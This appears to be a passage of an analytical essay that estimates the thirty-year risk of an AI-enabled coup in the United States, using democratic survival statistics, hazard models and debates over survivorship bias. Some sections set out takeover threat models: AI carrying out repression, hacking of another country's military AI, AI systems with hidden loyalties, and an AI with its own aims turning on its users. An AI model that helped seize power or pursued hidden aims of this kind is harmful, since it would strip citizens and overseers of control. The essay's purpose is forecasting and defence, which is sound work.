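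Preferring the recent rate assumes that the decline was permanent. Successful coups became more frequent again in Africa in the early 2020s, including those in Niger and Gabon in 2023. The dataset is also still changing. On the project's website, Powell added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and announced larger updates that will lead to substantial revisions.

The American hazard has changed a great deal too. On Polity's data, Treisman's model estimates it at up to 1 in 25 a year at several points in the nineteenth century, around the Civil War and in the Gilded Age. On V-Dem's data it reached 1 in 8 in the 1930s, because V-Dem counts the United States as a young democracy then and the economy was in turmoil. On this model, a forecaster at either peak should have expected the hazard to fall, because depressions end and a democracy that survives gets older and usually richer. Assuming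 instead that the hazard would stay at its peak for thirty years would have given a 71% chance of breakdown in the first case and 98% in the second.

The same mistake is possible in the other direction. When the hazard changes from year to year, the total risk is one minus the product of the chances of surviving each year. Suppose the hazard stays at 0.04% a year for ten years, then rises to 1% a year for the next twenty because AI has made a takeover easier. The thirty-year probability is then 18.5%, even though the first ten years would have looked like the reassuring record. The 1% is invented, but the example shows that a low current hazard does not limit the thirty-year risk unless there is some reason to expect the hazard to stay low.

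A forecaster could also consider a much longer period. States have existed for about five thousand years, and nearly all of them were dictatorships until the last two hundred. Some Greek cities came close to proper democracy for a couple of centuries, but small states with democratic features tended to lose them as they grew or as larger neighbours absorbed them. Someone who gives this history a lot of weight might think there is a four-in-five chance that a much smaller share of people will live in democracies a thousand years from now than today.

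Another possible reference class is social trends that have already lasted two centuries. The estimate then depends on how often such trends last many more centuries, rather than on how often states have been democratic. Witch-hunting, for example, took off in Europe in the early sixteenth century and had practically vanished by the early eighteenth, but Christianity and Islam spread and lasted, and the rise of states has never reversed. There is no proper list of such trends, and one drawn from history books would probably make trends look more durable than they are, because historians are more likely to have recorded the ancient trends that lasted.

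Without such a list, one can fall back on a rule that uses only the trend's age. If the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the trend's life, a trend that has lasted *T* years has a *T* / (*T* + *t*) chance of lasting at least *t* more. For democracy, taken to be 200 years old, the chance of ending within a thousand years is 83%, close to the four in five above, and the chance of ending within thirty years is 13%.

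The 13% estimate depends on this rule's assumption that the hazard falls as the trend ages, which places a good part of the risk early. If the hazard were constant, an 80% risk over a thousand years would mean a risk of only 4.7% over the next thirty years. Two people could therefore agree about democracy's long-run prospects while their estimates for the next thirty years differed almost threefold.

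Neither number is a forecast for the United States, because democracy could decline worldwide while surviving there, or fail there while spreading elsewhere. The long view is also least reliable over the longest horizons. In a thousand years, machines may do all the work and people may have changed beyond recognition, so it might be more sensible to start from even odds than to apply any historical rate. There is less reason to set aside the historical record when forecasting the next thirty years.

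### Davidson's ten per cent

Davidson didn't specify a time period when he gave his 10% estimate on AXRP. *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments* is a July 2025 interview with him released by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. Asked there about the next thirty years, he guessed about 10% and said he was thinking of the United States. He added that he would say around 2% if he ignored AI and considered only existing political trends.

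Davidson didn't explain where the 2% came from, but it is almost identical to the 2.1% that follows from Treisman's V-Dem hazard, so the two seem to nearly agree on the risk over the next thirty years without AI. In Davidson's estimates, AI multiplies the odds by a little over five, less than the ninefold increase needed to reach 10% from Treisman's Polity estimate. It is not quite clear whether the 10% includes the 2%. If the two risks are separate, the total is about 12%.

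Davidson's reasons for the higher number are partly political. In the Cognitive Revolution transcript, he expects AI to improve quickly, but he also mentions the lack of interest in regulating AI companies and a president who is succeeding in expanding his powers. A forecaster who starts from an American hazard estimated for 2018 and then adjusts for Davidson's reasons should include the political ones, since the old estimate couldn't have included them. A forecaster who starts from Davidson's 2% risks counting them twice, because that figure already allows for existing political trends.

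The arithmetic Davidson offered on AXRP only loosely supports his round number, since his two 40% steps give 16% if they are independent. He then said the answer should perhaps be higher, because either a company or the executive branch could carry out the takeover. If each route had an independent 16% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 29%. His round number could thus nearly triple without him changing his mind about any single step. Reasoning through the steps has its own version of the reference class problem, since the result depends on how one divides up the ways a takeover could happen.

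A constant hazard doesn't fit Davidson's view either. He said on The Cognitive Revolution that he expects a dangerous period and then a much safer one, once AI systems throughout the government and military reliably protect the balance of power. If he is right, most of his 10% risk could fall within a few years, whereas spreading it evenly over thirty years would put only 1.7% in the first five. He gave no number for the next five years, but he thought it impossible to rule out that AI would automate AI research within three years, a few people would control superintelligent systems by the fourth, and a takeover would follow in the fifth.

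## The argument that rich, old democracies are safe

Davidson and Treisman both put the risk to American democracy without AI very low. A sceptic about AI coups could go further and argue that it would stay low even with AI:

1. Rich, long-lived democracies have almost never broken down from within.
2. The country most likely to lead in AI is a rich, long-lived democracy.
3. Whatever protected such democracies in the past will still work when AI is powerful.
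4. So an AI-enabled coup in the leading country is very unlikely.

Few people, if any, have publicly defended the whole argument. The political scientists whose evidence supports the first premise were writing about democracy in general. The fullest list of reasons to accept the third premise comes from 80,000 Hours, which presents them as objections to its own view and still considers the risk very concerning. The argument is still worth spelling out because people who find an American coup hard to imagine are probably relying on something like it.

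### The survival record

Rich countries are much more likely than poor ones to be democracies. Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, asked whether this is because growth turns dictatorships into democracies or because democracies survive better where people are rich. They classified the regimes of 135 countries between 1950 and 1990, leaving out six that got at least half their income from oil, and found much stronger support for the second. Some dictatorships lasted for years in fairly rich places, such as Singapore and East Germany, but democracies were less likely to break down at each higher level of income. The incomes below are per head, in 1985 dollars adjusted for purchasing power.

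| Income | Years of democracy observed | Breakdowns | Yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 72 | 9 | 12.5% |
| $1,001–2,000 | 245 | 14 | 5.7% |
| $2,001–3,000 | 184 | 7 | 3.8% |
| $3,001–4,000 | 150 | 5 | 3.3% |
| $4,001–5,000 | 107 | 2 | 1.9% |
| $5,001–6,000 | 113 | 1 | 0.9% |
| $6,001–7,000 | 121 | 1 | 0.8% |
| Above $7,000 | 619 | 0 | 0% |

The richest democracy to fall was Argentina, which had a per capita income of $6,055 in 1975, the year before its coup. Thirty-two democracies spent a combined 736 years above that level, and none of them fell. Przeworski and Limongi also cite John Londregan and Keith Poole, who found that coups between 1950 and 1982 were 21 times more likely in the poorest countries than in the wealthiest.

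Poor democracies were much more likely than rich ones to fall during recessions. Below $2,000, 12 democracies fell in 107 years of shrinking or stagnant income. Between $2,001 and $6,000, six fell in 120 such years. Above $6,000, only Argentina fell in 136 such years. (The article's text gives 252 years for the rich group, but its table adds up to 136.) Income still affected democracies' survival after accounting for workers' average schooling, and its effect was much stronger than that of schooling.

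Treisman used a longer record and more variables. His survival models estimate a democracy's hazard from how long it has lasted and what it is like. They assume that the hazard follows a Weibull distribution, which in its standard form means

*h*(*t*) = *p* *t*^(*p* − 1) × exp(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …)

Here *t* is how long the democracy has lasted. The hazard falls over time if *p* is below 1 and rises if *p* is above 1. The *x*s are the country's characteristics, such as income and growth. Raising *x*₁ by one unit multiplies the hazard by exp(*b*₁) at every *t*, and the other *x*s work the same way.

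In the main Polity model, the hazard ratio for the logarithm of income is 0.54, so doubling a country's income cuts the hazard by about a third. Each extra percentage point of growth multiplies the hazard by 0.92, and each past breakdown of democracy multiplies it by more than four. Whether a country has a president or a parliamentary government makes no clear difference. Long experience of democracy appears to protect strongly against breakdown, but its hazard ratio is hard to interpret alone because the Weibull curve also allows the hazard to change as a democracy ages.

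Commentators often compare the United States to Weimar Germany or to Chile under Salvador Allende, and Treisman used the model to judge whether such comparisons make sense. In the model, Germany's hazard of democratic breakdown in 1932 was 115 times the American hazard in 2018, and Chile's in 1972, the year before Augusto Pinochet's coup, was 234 times the American hazard. Income explains only a small part of these gaps, because even a tenfold difference in income changes the hazard only about fourfold. The rest must come from factors like Germany's short experience of democracy and its collapsing economy.

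An earlier version of the model, which Treisman described in Good Authority, gave lower multiples (78 for Germany and 203 for Chile), but the gap is very large in every version. Of the democracies that failed, Greece in 1949 came closest to the United States, and its hazard was still about five times as high.

He also calculated how bad a recession would have to be to raise the American hazard to Chile's level. Output would have to shrink by about 62% in a year, or 42% on V-Dem's measure, and either would be worse than the Great Depression. The 62% follows from the model's coefficients. If each lost point of growth divides the hazard by 0.92, multiplying it by 234 takes about 65 points, roughly the distance from normal American growth to a 62% contraction. No rich democracy has been through anything like this in peacetime, so the figure assumes the formula holds far outside ordinary experience.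 Even in such a year, the chance of breakdown would be only about 11%.

The model did fairly well at predicting which democracies would fail. Using data up to 2017, Treisman listed the 20 electoral democracies and the 20 liberal democracies most at risk. In 2019–20, V-Dem recorded seven failures among electoral democracies, four of which he had listed, and four among liberal democracies, all of which he had listed. A machine-learning model with about 450 variables had identified three in each category. In another test, models using only income and state capacity, with data up to 1999, predicted 22 breakdowns for 2000–2018 on Polity's measure, and 22 occurred. On V-Dem's measure, they predicted 19, and 40 occurred. These tests show that the models can distinguish fragile democracies from sturdy ones, but the sturdiest fail too rarely for the tests to show whether their hazard is 0.04% or 0.4%.

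*Why Democracies Survive* (Brownlee and Miao, 2022) reached a similar conclusion from 5,563 country-years between 1920 and 2019. It estimated that an average electoral democracy with an income of $1,000 per person has slightly more than a one-in-three chance of lasting twenty years. The chance rises to 60% at $5,000, 75% at $10,000 and 97% at $20,000. If the risk is the same every year, a 97% chance of lasting twenty years implies a yearly risk of breakdown of about 0.15%. That is nearly four times Treisman's Polity estimate for the United States, which is much richer and has been a democracy for longer than most.

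Leaving out foreign occupation, Treisman found no democratic breakdown at an income above about $26,000 or after more than 52 years of democracy. People often treat such limits as a ceiling above which democracies don't fail, though they are only the highest levels at which one has failed so far. Argentina was the richest democracy to have failed until the late 2010s, when Turkey ceased to be a democracy at an income about 70% higher, by Brownlee and Miao's figures. The ceiling also depends on how researchers treat cases that are hard to classify. Polity records a breakdown in France in 1958, when Charles de Gaulle came to power, but Treisman left it out of his count of how democracies end because it didn't fit any of his categories.

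### Does the United States still fit the premise?

Brownlee and Miao count a country as backsliding if its V-Dem score for electoral democracy falls by 0.1. According to the V-Dem Institute, the American score fell from 0.84 to 0.74 in 2025, which just meets that standard. Of the 30 countries they count as backsliding between 2000 and 2019, 22 avoided a breakdown. Brownlee and Miao find this reassuring, though they also cite another study in which more than two-thirds of backsliding democracies eventually broke down. The results probably differ largely because the studies define backsliding differently and follow countries for different lengths of time.

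Levitsky and Way (2023), in *Democracy's Surprising Resilience*, argued that fears of a global authoritarian resurgence had not come true. But Levitsky, Way and Ziblatt (2026), in *The Price of American Authoritarianism*, argued that the United States had come under authoritarian government in 2025, although they think this is reversible. If they are right, the first premise has a very large exception. The premise still holds if V-Dem is right that the country remains an electoral democracy.

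The premise that rich, old democracies are safe is also only about breakdown, not erosion. *The Value of Tyrannophobia*, a reply to Brownlee and Miao, accepts that wealth protects democracies from dying but argues that we should worry about erosion, and that much more of it is easy to imagine in the United States. Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, found that even wealthy, long-standing democracies are vulnerable to erosion if they are highly unequal. Treisman found no link between inequality and breakdown. Both results could be true, since erosion and breakdown are different outcomes, and together they suggest that the record is more reassuring about an abrupt AI-enabled coup than about a leader who uses AI to remove checks one at a time.

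### Who will lead in AI?

The second premise is plausible today because the leading AI companies are American, but it could stop being true. Forethought says a plotter with global ambitions would likely target the United States "or whichever country leads on superhuman AI", and that country could be China. China isn't a democracy, so the survival of rich democracies wouldn't be evidence about a seizure of power there.

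A Chinese lead could endanger democracies elsewhere too. The first premise covers only breakdowns from within, but rich, established democracies have also fallen to foreign armies. Germany occupied Denmark, Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands in 1940, and the fall in the Dutch score that year is the largest one-year drop in V-Dem's liberal democracy index. An AI-enabled attack might not need an occupying army. 80,000 Hours suggests that a country with a strong advantage in hacking could take control of another country's military AI systems and use them to stage a coup.

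The leader in AI could also be a company. If it is American, the second premise is still true, but the plotter might be its chief executive. No company executive was responsible for any of the breakdowns in Treisman's Polity data, so the record contains little evidence about how well democracies resist a plot by one. 80,000 Hours expects governments to seek more control over AI as it becomes more powerful, perhaps by merging development into a single project. Presidents and officials could then be the plotters again, with more capable AI under their control.

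Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion applies only to the leading country. Plotters in poorer or younger democracies could acquire powerful AI later, and the historical record is much less reassuring for those countries.

### What protected rich democracies

The third premise is that the old protection will last, so anyone defending the argument needs to know what that protection was. Political scientists have proposed several answers.

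Przeworski and Limongi suggest that people in rich countries have less to gain from dictatorship and more to lose by fighting for it. In their account, a political group that gets some share of national income under democracy can accept that share or fight for a dictatorship that would give it everything. If extra money matters less to people who already have plenty, the group gains less from dictatorship in a rich country. Fighting also destroys factories and infrastructure, and a rich country takes longer to recover. They call this account plausible but hard to prove.

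The first half of the argument, that the gain from seizing power shrinks as a country gets richer, needs a stronger assumption than it seems to. Economists often assume that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income. If so, a group that goes from half of national income to all of it gains ln 2 in satisfaction, however rich the country is. The gain shrinks with wealth only if satisfaction levels off faster than that. The second half of the argument assumes that the takeover is destructive. A plotter who could take control of a country's computer systems and robots without a fight would avoid much of that destruction.

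Levitsky and Way argue in *The Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave* that capitalist development makes it extremely hard for a leader to monopolize power, because it creates many sources of money and influence outside the state. In 2022 the World Bank classed 53 countries without oil-based economies as high-income, and Freedom House rated all of them free except Hungary and Singapore. Levitsky and Way exclude oil states because oil can make a country rich without spreading resources through society.

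That exception shows that a high national income isn't enough to protect a democracy. Wealth from AI could be spread as widely as wealth from ordinary industry, or concentrated like oil wealth. 80,000 Hours describes a future in which AI companies supply most of a government's revenue, so the government no longer needs productive, tax-paying citizens. Such a country would still be rich, but on Levitsky and Way's account it would have lost much of what made wealth protect democracy.

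Brownlee and Miao also attribute democratic survival to productive, non-oil wealth, and they add the momentum of party competition. An elected leader who wants to stay in power permanently needs a large coalition of elites and ordinary people to overcome rival parties and former supporters who don't want a dictatorship. In 2013, for example, Rafael Correa seemed to be taking Ecuador towards authoritarian rule. By 2017 he had given up on re-election and backed Lenín Moreno as his successor, and Moreno then reversed much of what Correa had done. Brownlee and Miao limit this claim to countries where the army doesn't intervene and large-scale repression isn't an option. Forethought worries that AI could carry out the repression.

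Public opinion and the norms of politicians might also protect democracies, but Treisman found little evidence for either. He reanalysed a large study of public support for democracy and found that changes in support had almost no effect on the quality of liberal democracies. Another study had linked democratic breakdowns in Latin America to politicians' and soldiers' hostility to democracy, but the link disappeared when he removed Argentina and Uruguay, where the military carried out four of the five breakdowns. He concluded that radical generals who favour dictatorship are dangerous and that American generals don't fit that description. If the protection comes from generals' attitudes, it depends on generals continuing to control the country's armed force.

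It isn't clear from the statistics which explanation is right. When Treisman added inequality, oil income and state capacity to the Polity model, state capacity appeared strongly protective, while income no longer made a clear difference. Income and state capacity are highly correlated (0.86), so their effects are hard to separate. Treisman points out that forecasters don't need to separate them as long as the two continue to go together. But defending the third premise does require separating them, because AI might affect them differently, for example by making a state far more capable while leaving less wealth in private hands.

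### Would the protection still work?

A high survival rate can't establish the third premise, however long the record is. Take two explanations of why the United States has been safe. One is that its wealth and influence are spread so widely that nobody could control the country by any means. The other is that plotters could never find enough soldiers and officials to help them. Both fit the record equally well. Suppose that with powerful AI the yearly hazard would stay at 0.04% if the first is right but rise to 1% if the second is. The chance of breakdown over thirty years would then be 1.2% or 26%. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely would put it at about 14%, and another fifty safe years without powerful AI wouldn't give them any reason to change their mind. (The 1% is invented, but the reasoning doesn't depend on it.)

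Treisman doesn't claim the record can do more than this. He built his models to forecast, not to establish causes, and he calls the uncertainty about the true causes of democratic stability "itself disturbing". The published version of his study, *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (Treisman 2023), includes the caveat "Of course, patterns could change, and the data available are far from perfect."

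The third premise must therefore rest on reasons to think that democracies could resist a plotter with powerful AI, and there are some good ones. The people who now hold power in a democracy include voters, journalists and campaigners as well as legislators and judges. They don't want to lose that power, and 80,000 Hours expects them to fight hard if they can tell what is going on. Most wealthy people and most AI companies would also lose out if one small group took over. These groups would have their own AI to defend themselves with. A legislature could use it to check what the army was buying, and a court could use it to examine more evidence than its staff could read. Auditors could look for secret loyalties in an AI system by testing it in many situations, studying its internal workings or searching its training data.

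AI capabilities might also spread widely. If AI speeds up AI research only a little, no developer will get far ahead. If progress depends less on expensive training and more on the computing power a model uses while answering, more companies will be able to compete. A plotter would then face opponents with similar tools. Some plotters might also be afraid to rely on AI, because a system with hidden aims of its own could turn on them after the coup.

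80,000 Hours also considers the possibility that AI will never become powerful enough for these risks to matter. That would make an AI-enabled coup unlikely, but it wouldn't support the third premise, which is about what happens when AI is powerful. A sceptic who relies on this possibility is forecasting how technology will develop and doesn't need the record of rich democracies.

The argument that people will defend their power is probably the best of these reasons, but it has two weaknesses. One is that a sitting president, who already holds power, is also one of the most likely plotters. The other is that people with a common interest in stopping a coup still have to act together and in time. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Dahomey, now Benin, where 60 soldiers deposed President Christophe Soglo in 1967. Small groups can succeed because everyone who might stop them is confused, frightened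 or waiting to see what others do. Independent media and courts would make it harder to keep people confused in a rich democracy. But powerful AI could help a plotter spread confusion as well as help defenders see through it, and the defenders would be at a serious disadvantage if the plotter's systems were much better. 80,000 Hours therefore recommends giving legislatures and auditors access to the most capable systems, even those too dangerous to release to the public.

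## Whether survival shows strength or selection

People often sum up the record of rich, old democracies by saying that consolidated democracies don't fall. This may be true in part because people don't call a democracy "consolidated" if it later falls, and because the weakest democracies fell too early to become old. A forecaster has to allow for both before treating long survival as a sign of strength.

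### A label that failure removes

Nobody can observe consolidation directly. People infer it from a democracy's survival, and they tend to stop calling a democracy consolidated once it fails. After Venezuela's democracy failed in 2008, a defender of the slogan could reply that it had never properly consolidated, despite lasting half a century. That may be right, but if people withdraw the label after every failure, it can't help predict which democracy will fail next.

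Hungary shows how quickly a country can change categories. In the abstract of his 2018 paper, Treisman wrote that the quality of democracy was deteriorating in Hungary, while Russia and Turkey had reverted to authoritarianism. By the Freedom House and V-Dem measures, Hungary's democracy broke down that same year, although the country belonged to the European Union and had an income of about $26,000 per person.

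Hungary also seems to have set a new record income for a failed democracy, which Treisman had put at $22,000 in his 2018 article for Good Authority. The increase probably comes from Hungary and not from a change of price base, because the record on Polity's measure in his 2021 draft is still $22,000, for Malaysia in 2014. The price bases can't be compared directly, since the draft uses historical incomes from the Maddison Project and mentions 2011 prices, while the article gives no price base. Anyone who treated $22,000 as a safe level in early 2018 would have counted Hungary as safe.

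The record for age fell instead. Treisman reported in the article that no democracy had failed after surviving for 65 years, and in the draft he lowered this to 52. New events can only raise such a record, so the change must come from the data. It may be because he dropped one of his four datasets, which ended in 2015, and added the Lexical Index. Both of the draft's records would be far higher if Treisman had accepted Polity's claim that American democracy ended in 2020.

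Other writers put the threshold elsewhere. The National Interest's *Economic Instability Endangers Democracy* cites a figure of roughly $10,000, above which democracies were thought safe, but Turkey turned authoritarian at $10,975. Treisman's draft gives Turkey's income in 2018 as $19,000. Most of that gap probably comes from different ways of converting incomes to dollars and adjusting for prices, so a "safe" income means little unless the writer specifies how it was measured.

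A definition based on age or income avoids the circularity only if people keep it when a country that meets it fails. Venezuela would have met a threshold of fifty years of democracy in 2007, and Hungary would have met an income threshold of $20,000 in 2018. Adding a requirement for public support for democracy would not have helped, because support tended to rise in both countries as the quality of democracy fell. Requiring both fifty years and $20,000 would have excluded both countries, and none of the failures Treisman accepts contradicts that rule. But anyone who proposes it now already knows which countries it has to exclude, so only future cases can test it.

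### Why old democracies look safer

Even with a fixed definition, old democracies would look safer than young ones if countries differed in strength from the start. Suppose a hundred countries become democracies in the same year. Fifty are fragile, with a 5% chance of breaking down each year, and fifty are sturdy, with a 0.5% chance. No country ever changes type, and none that fails comes back. The expected number left after *t* years is

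50 × 0.95^*t* + 50 × 0.995^*t*

| Years | Fragile democracies left | Sturdy democracies left | Share that are sturdy | Average yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 2.75% |
| 10 | 30 | 48 | 61% | 2.24% |
| 20 | 18 | 45 | 72% | 1.78% |
| 50 | 4 | 39 | 91% | 0.90% |
| 100 | 0.3 | 30 | 99% | 0.54% |

In the example, about 43 democracies remain after fifty years, and 91% of them are sturdy. Although no country became safer, the average hazard has fallen by two-thirds because the less sturdy democracies broke down faster. Someone who saw only the breakdowns might wrongly conclude that democracies grow stronger as their institutions settle.

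Democracies may well grow stronger with age, but their breakdown rate would also fall with age if the weak ones failed early and left the strong ones behind. Treisman's survival models reduce this problem by controlling for income, growth and political history, but they can't control for unmeasured differences. His finding that democracies with past breakdowns are more likely to fail has the same ambiguity. A breakdown might damage a country's later attempts at democracy, or it might only reveal that the country was already fragile.

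If conditions stay the same, a forecaster can use a democracy's age to estimate its risk of breakdown without knowing why age matters. In the example, a new democracy has a 46% chance of breaking down within thirty years, and one that has already lasted fifty years has a 20% chance.

The distinction matters to anyone trying to protect a fragile democracy. If democracies strengthen with age, helping one through its first fifty years could make it safe. If older democracies break down less often only because the fragile ones have already failed, a country with a 5% annual risk of breakdown will still face that risk in its fifty-first year.

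The average hazard in the table never falls below the sturdy group's 0.5%, however long the survivors last. Older countries are more likely to belong to the sturdy group, but forecasters can only learn how sturdy that group is by watching how often its members fail.

### Consolidated or lucky

*Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation* (Svolik, 2008) addresses this problem with a statistical model. An ordinary survival model gives every democracy some risk of breakdown. Svolik's model instead divides democracies into consolidated ones, which have no risk of returning to dictatorship, and transitional ones, which are at risk but may survive for a time because of favourable circumstances. Nobody can directly observe which group a surviving democracy belongs to, so the model estimates the probability that it is consolidated from its characteristics and how long it has lasted.

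The general logic of such models is simple. If a share *π* of new democracies is consolidated, and a transitional one has a chance *S*(*t*) of lasting *t* years, then the chance that a democracy still standing after *t* years is consolidated is

*π* / (*π* + (1 − *π*) *S*(*t*))

With *π* at one half and a 5% yearly hazard for transitional democracies, this comes to 74% after twenty years and 93% after fifty.

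Svolik found that economic development, the type of executive and a country's authoritarian past affected whether a democracy consolidated, but only recessions affected when a transitional democracy fell. He also concluded that earlier studies had understated the danger to young democracies and overstated the danger to old ones, and that many existing democracies really were consolidated. This supports relying on the survival record, because it suggests that most old democracies have not survived by luck alone.

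But Svolik assumed that consolidated democracies face no risk, and his model can't test that assumption because it classifies any democracy that fails as transitional, whatever its age. The model can show that the hazard becomes very low among old democracies, but the data could hardly distinguish a hazard of zero from 0.1% a year, which would mean a risk of about 3% over thirty years. Even if the hazard were zero, that would apply only to the kinds of breakdown that occurred in the data.

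### Whether wealth did the protecting

If surviving democracies are sturdier, their wealth may not be the reason. Income could protect democracy, democracy could raise income, or some older factor could cause both. The answer would matter to a forecaster if AI made the United States much richer. In Treisman's main model, doubling American income would cut the hazard by about a third, but a forecaster should apply that reduction only if income itself protects democracy.

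Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2004), in *Income and Democracy*, doubted that it does. The United States is richer and more democratic than Colombia, but the two countries have differed in many other ways for centuries. A better test is whether Colombia becomes more democratic as it becomes richer. Leaving out some control variables, their equation was

*d*(*i*, *t*) = *α* *d*(*i*, *t* − 1) + *γ* *y*(*i*, *t* − 1) + *μ*(*t*) + *δ*(*i*) + *u*(*i*, *t*)

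Here *d* is country *i*'s democracy score in period *t*, *y* is the logarithm of its income, and *γ* is the effect of income. The term *μ* captures changes that affect every country at once, *δ* captures whatever stays constant about a country, and *u* is everything else. When they included *δ*, the link between income and democracy disappeared, both in the postwar data and over the whole twentieth century. They also tried to isolate income changes that democracy was unlikely to have caused, using past savings rates and the incomes of trading partners. Neither method showed an effect, though they accept that both methods are imperfect.

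Over the past 500 years, however, the countries that grew fastest tended to become the most democratic. Acemoglu and his co-authors suggest that events such as European colonization set some countries on a path to prosperity and democracy and others toward poverty and dictatorship. Among former colonies, the long-run link between growth and democracy disappeared when they accounted for population density in 1500, the date of independence and early limits on the executive.

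Acemoglu, Robinson and colleagues (2009) looked more directly at survival in a later paper, *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis*. They found that democracies poorer than the world average had more coups, but that democracies poorer than their own usual level did not. They also found no effect of income when they modelled movements into and out of democracy together and allowed for lasting differences between countries. If they are right, a democracy doesn't become safer just by getting richer.

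These results leave more room for doubt than that suggests. In the 2009 paper's regressions for the level of democracy, adding country effects cut the coefficient on income from 0.073 to 0.008 on Freedom House's scale. The new estimate had a standard error of 0.034, so the original 0.073 is just within two standard errors of it. Many rich democracies already had top scores, so more income couldn't raise them. And if a country has never had a breakdown, we can't tell from its record whether being poorer would have led to one.

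The answer also depends on which years a study covers. Boix and Stokes (2003), in *Endogenous Democratization*, criticized Przeworski and Limongi for starting in 1950, when most rich countries were already democratic. Of the 20 countries that entered the data with incomes above $4,000, 17 were democracies, and all 17 were democracies when the data ended. Data that start in 1950 leave out any rich democracy that failed earlier, so they also have survivorship bias.

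Boix and Stokes therefore examined data from 1850 onward. They found that before the Second World War, higher income made countries much more likely to become democracies, but it protected existing democracies less clearly than it did after 1950. They also found that once a country was rich, extra income made very little difference to its risk of breakdown. This is compatible with Treisman's model, because a third of a very small risk is very little.

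In *Democracy, Development, and the International System*, Boix (2011) went back further, to 1820, and allowed for lasting differences between countries. He estimated that a permanent 10% rise in income raised a country's democracy score by about 0.02 in the long run, on a scale from 0 to 1. Acemoglu and his co-authors had found 0.025 without allowing for those differences, so most of the link seems to remain after allowing for them if the record is long enough, although the two studies used different measures of democracy. Boix thinks Acemoglu and his co-authors didn't find the link in their own long sample because it had only about 25 countries, with six observations for each. He also found that past income predicted later democracy but that past democracy didn't predict later income. A 2019 paper by Acemoglu and others argues that democracy causes growth, so the reverse effect remains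 in dispute.

Boix's study also suggests a possible third factor, the support of great powers. He argues that a democratic superpower will usually favour democracy in richer countries, where it is likely to be stable. The United States was that superpower for most of the period over which rich democracies have survived. Some of its allies may have remained democracies partly because of American backing, but the United States has no comparable protector.

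Treisman (2020) reviews the dispute in *Economic Development and Democracy* and concludes that income matters, at least over ten to twenty years. Income was a poor predictor of whether a democracy would survive the coming year, but a democracy's estimated chance of surviving twenty years rose from around zero at an income of $2,000 per person to near certainty at $10,000. He also doubts that colonial history can explain the pattern, because a country's colonial past and the origin of its legal system together predict less than a fifth of the variation in regimes today.

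The twenty-year estimates come from a linear model that would give probabilities well above 100% at American incomes, so they don't show how safe a very rich democracy is. Among V-Dem's liberal democracies, higher income didn't improve survival over one, five or ten years, and the favourable twenty-year estimate comes from just 57 observations. Higher income probably protects poor and middle-income democracies, but it is much less certain that a further increase would make the United States safer.

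### Hindsight and invasions

The people who rate past regimes usually know whether those regimes survived. Treisman considered V-Dem's measure of political polarization but rejected it, partly because experts who know that a democracy collapsed tend to assume it was divided the year before. Some of the ratings were also puzzling, such as those that ranked the United States in 2020 as more polarized than Germany in 1932 or Rwanda in 1994.

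Hindsight could also affect the democracy scores he did use. If experts mark a democracy down because they know it later failed, high-scoring democracies will look safer in the data than they would have at the time. His test forecasts for 2019–20 don't fully avoid this problem, because he used V-Dem scores released after those years.

Hindsight can also bias explanations. *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026), an essay in the Journal of Democracy, argues that older theories of democratic stability would have highlighted the risk of backsliding in the West, particularly in the United States. That may be true, but the essay appeared after the backsliding. The claim would be easier to judge with a list of the countries those theories would have wrongly identified as at risk.

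Treisman also leaves out foreign occupation when identifying the richest and oldest democracies to fail. Invasion and civil war together account for only 8% of breakdowns on Polity's measure and 10% on the Lexical Index. Setting invasions aside is reasonable when asking how often democracies fail from within, but internal failure can be hard to separate from invasion. The Lexical Index attributes the end of French democracy in 1940 to foreign occupation, yet France's parliament voted full powers to Marshal Pétain after the defeat.

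The occupied countries also show how much a democracy's survival can depend on events elsewhere. Allied armies drove the Germans out of Belgium, the Netherlands and France, and democracy returned early enough for the postwar data to include all three as stable, wealthy democracies. If Germany had won the war, they might not have been counted as surviving democracies, however strong their institutions had been.

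### Which threats the survivors met

Long survival is useful evidence even when it results from selection. In the example of the hundred democracies, the ones that lasted fifty years were sturdier on average, even though no individual country had improved, so a forecaster would have been right to worry less about them than about new ones. A forecaster asking whether the United States could withstand another recession or disputed election therefore has good reason to count its long survival in its favour.

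That reason weakens as the threat becomes less familiar, because the survivors were tested only by the threats they met. *The Crisis of American Democracy in Historical Context* lists four known threats to democracy: political polarization, conflict over who belongs to the political community, high and rising inequality, and executive aggrandizement. It looks for them in five earlier periods when many Americans feared for their democracy. The list does not include a plotter who can seize power without the help of soldiers and officials. Treisman himself points out that few long-established democracies have faced a demographic change like the one forecast for the United States, in which the largest racial group loses its majority.

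Survival can still be evidence of how a democracy would handle an unfamiliar threat if the qualities that helped it survive also help against the new threat. Suppose 80% of the sturdy democracies in the example could withstand a new threat, but only 40% of the fragile ones. The share able to withstand it would rise from 60% of the original hundred to about 76% of the 43 left after fifty years, a much smaller increase than the rise in the sturdy share from 50% to 91%. If the new threat called for entirely different qualities, so that 60% of each group could withstand it, the survivors would be no better prepared than the original hundred.

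## Few cases and a changing process

Even for familiar threats, the evidence that rich, old democracies are safe comes from few countries and almost no breakdowns, so their risk of breakdown is hard to estimate. The countries that count as democracies have also changed over the years, and so have the ways democracies end.

### What a clean record allows

Suppose a forecaster has 1,500 country-years of rich, old democracy without a single breakdown. (The number is illustrative, since it depends on the thresholds for income and age.) The observed rate is zero, but the hazard may not be. If the hazard is *h*, the chance of a clean record over *n* country-years is (1 − *h*)^*n*, which can be quite high when *h* is small. Statisticians often take as an upper bound the hazard at which that chance drops to 5%:

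*h* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. With 1,500 country-years, the bound is 0.2% a year, or 5.8% over thirty years.

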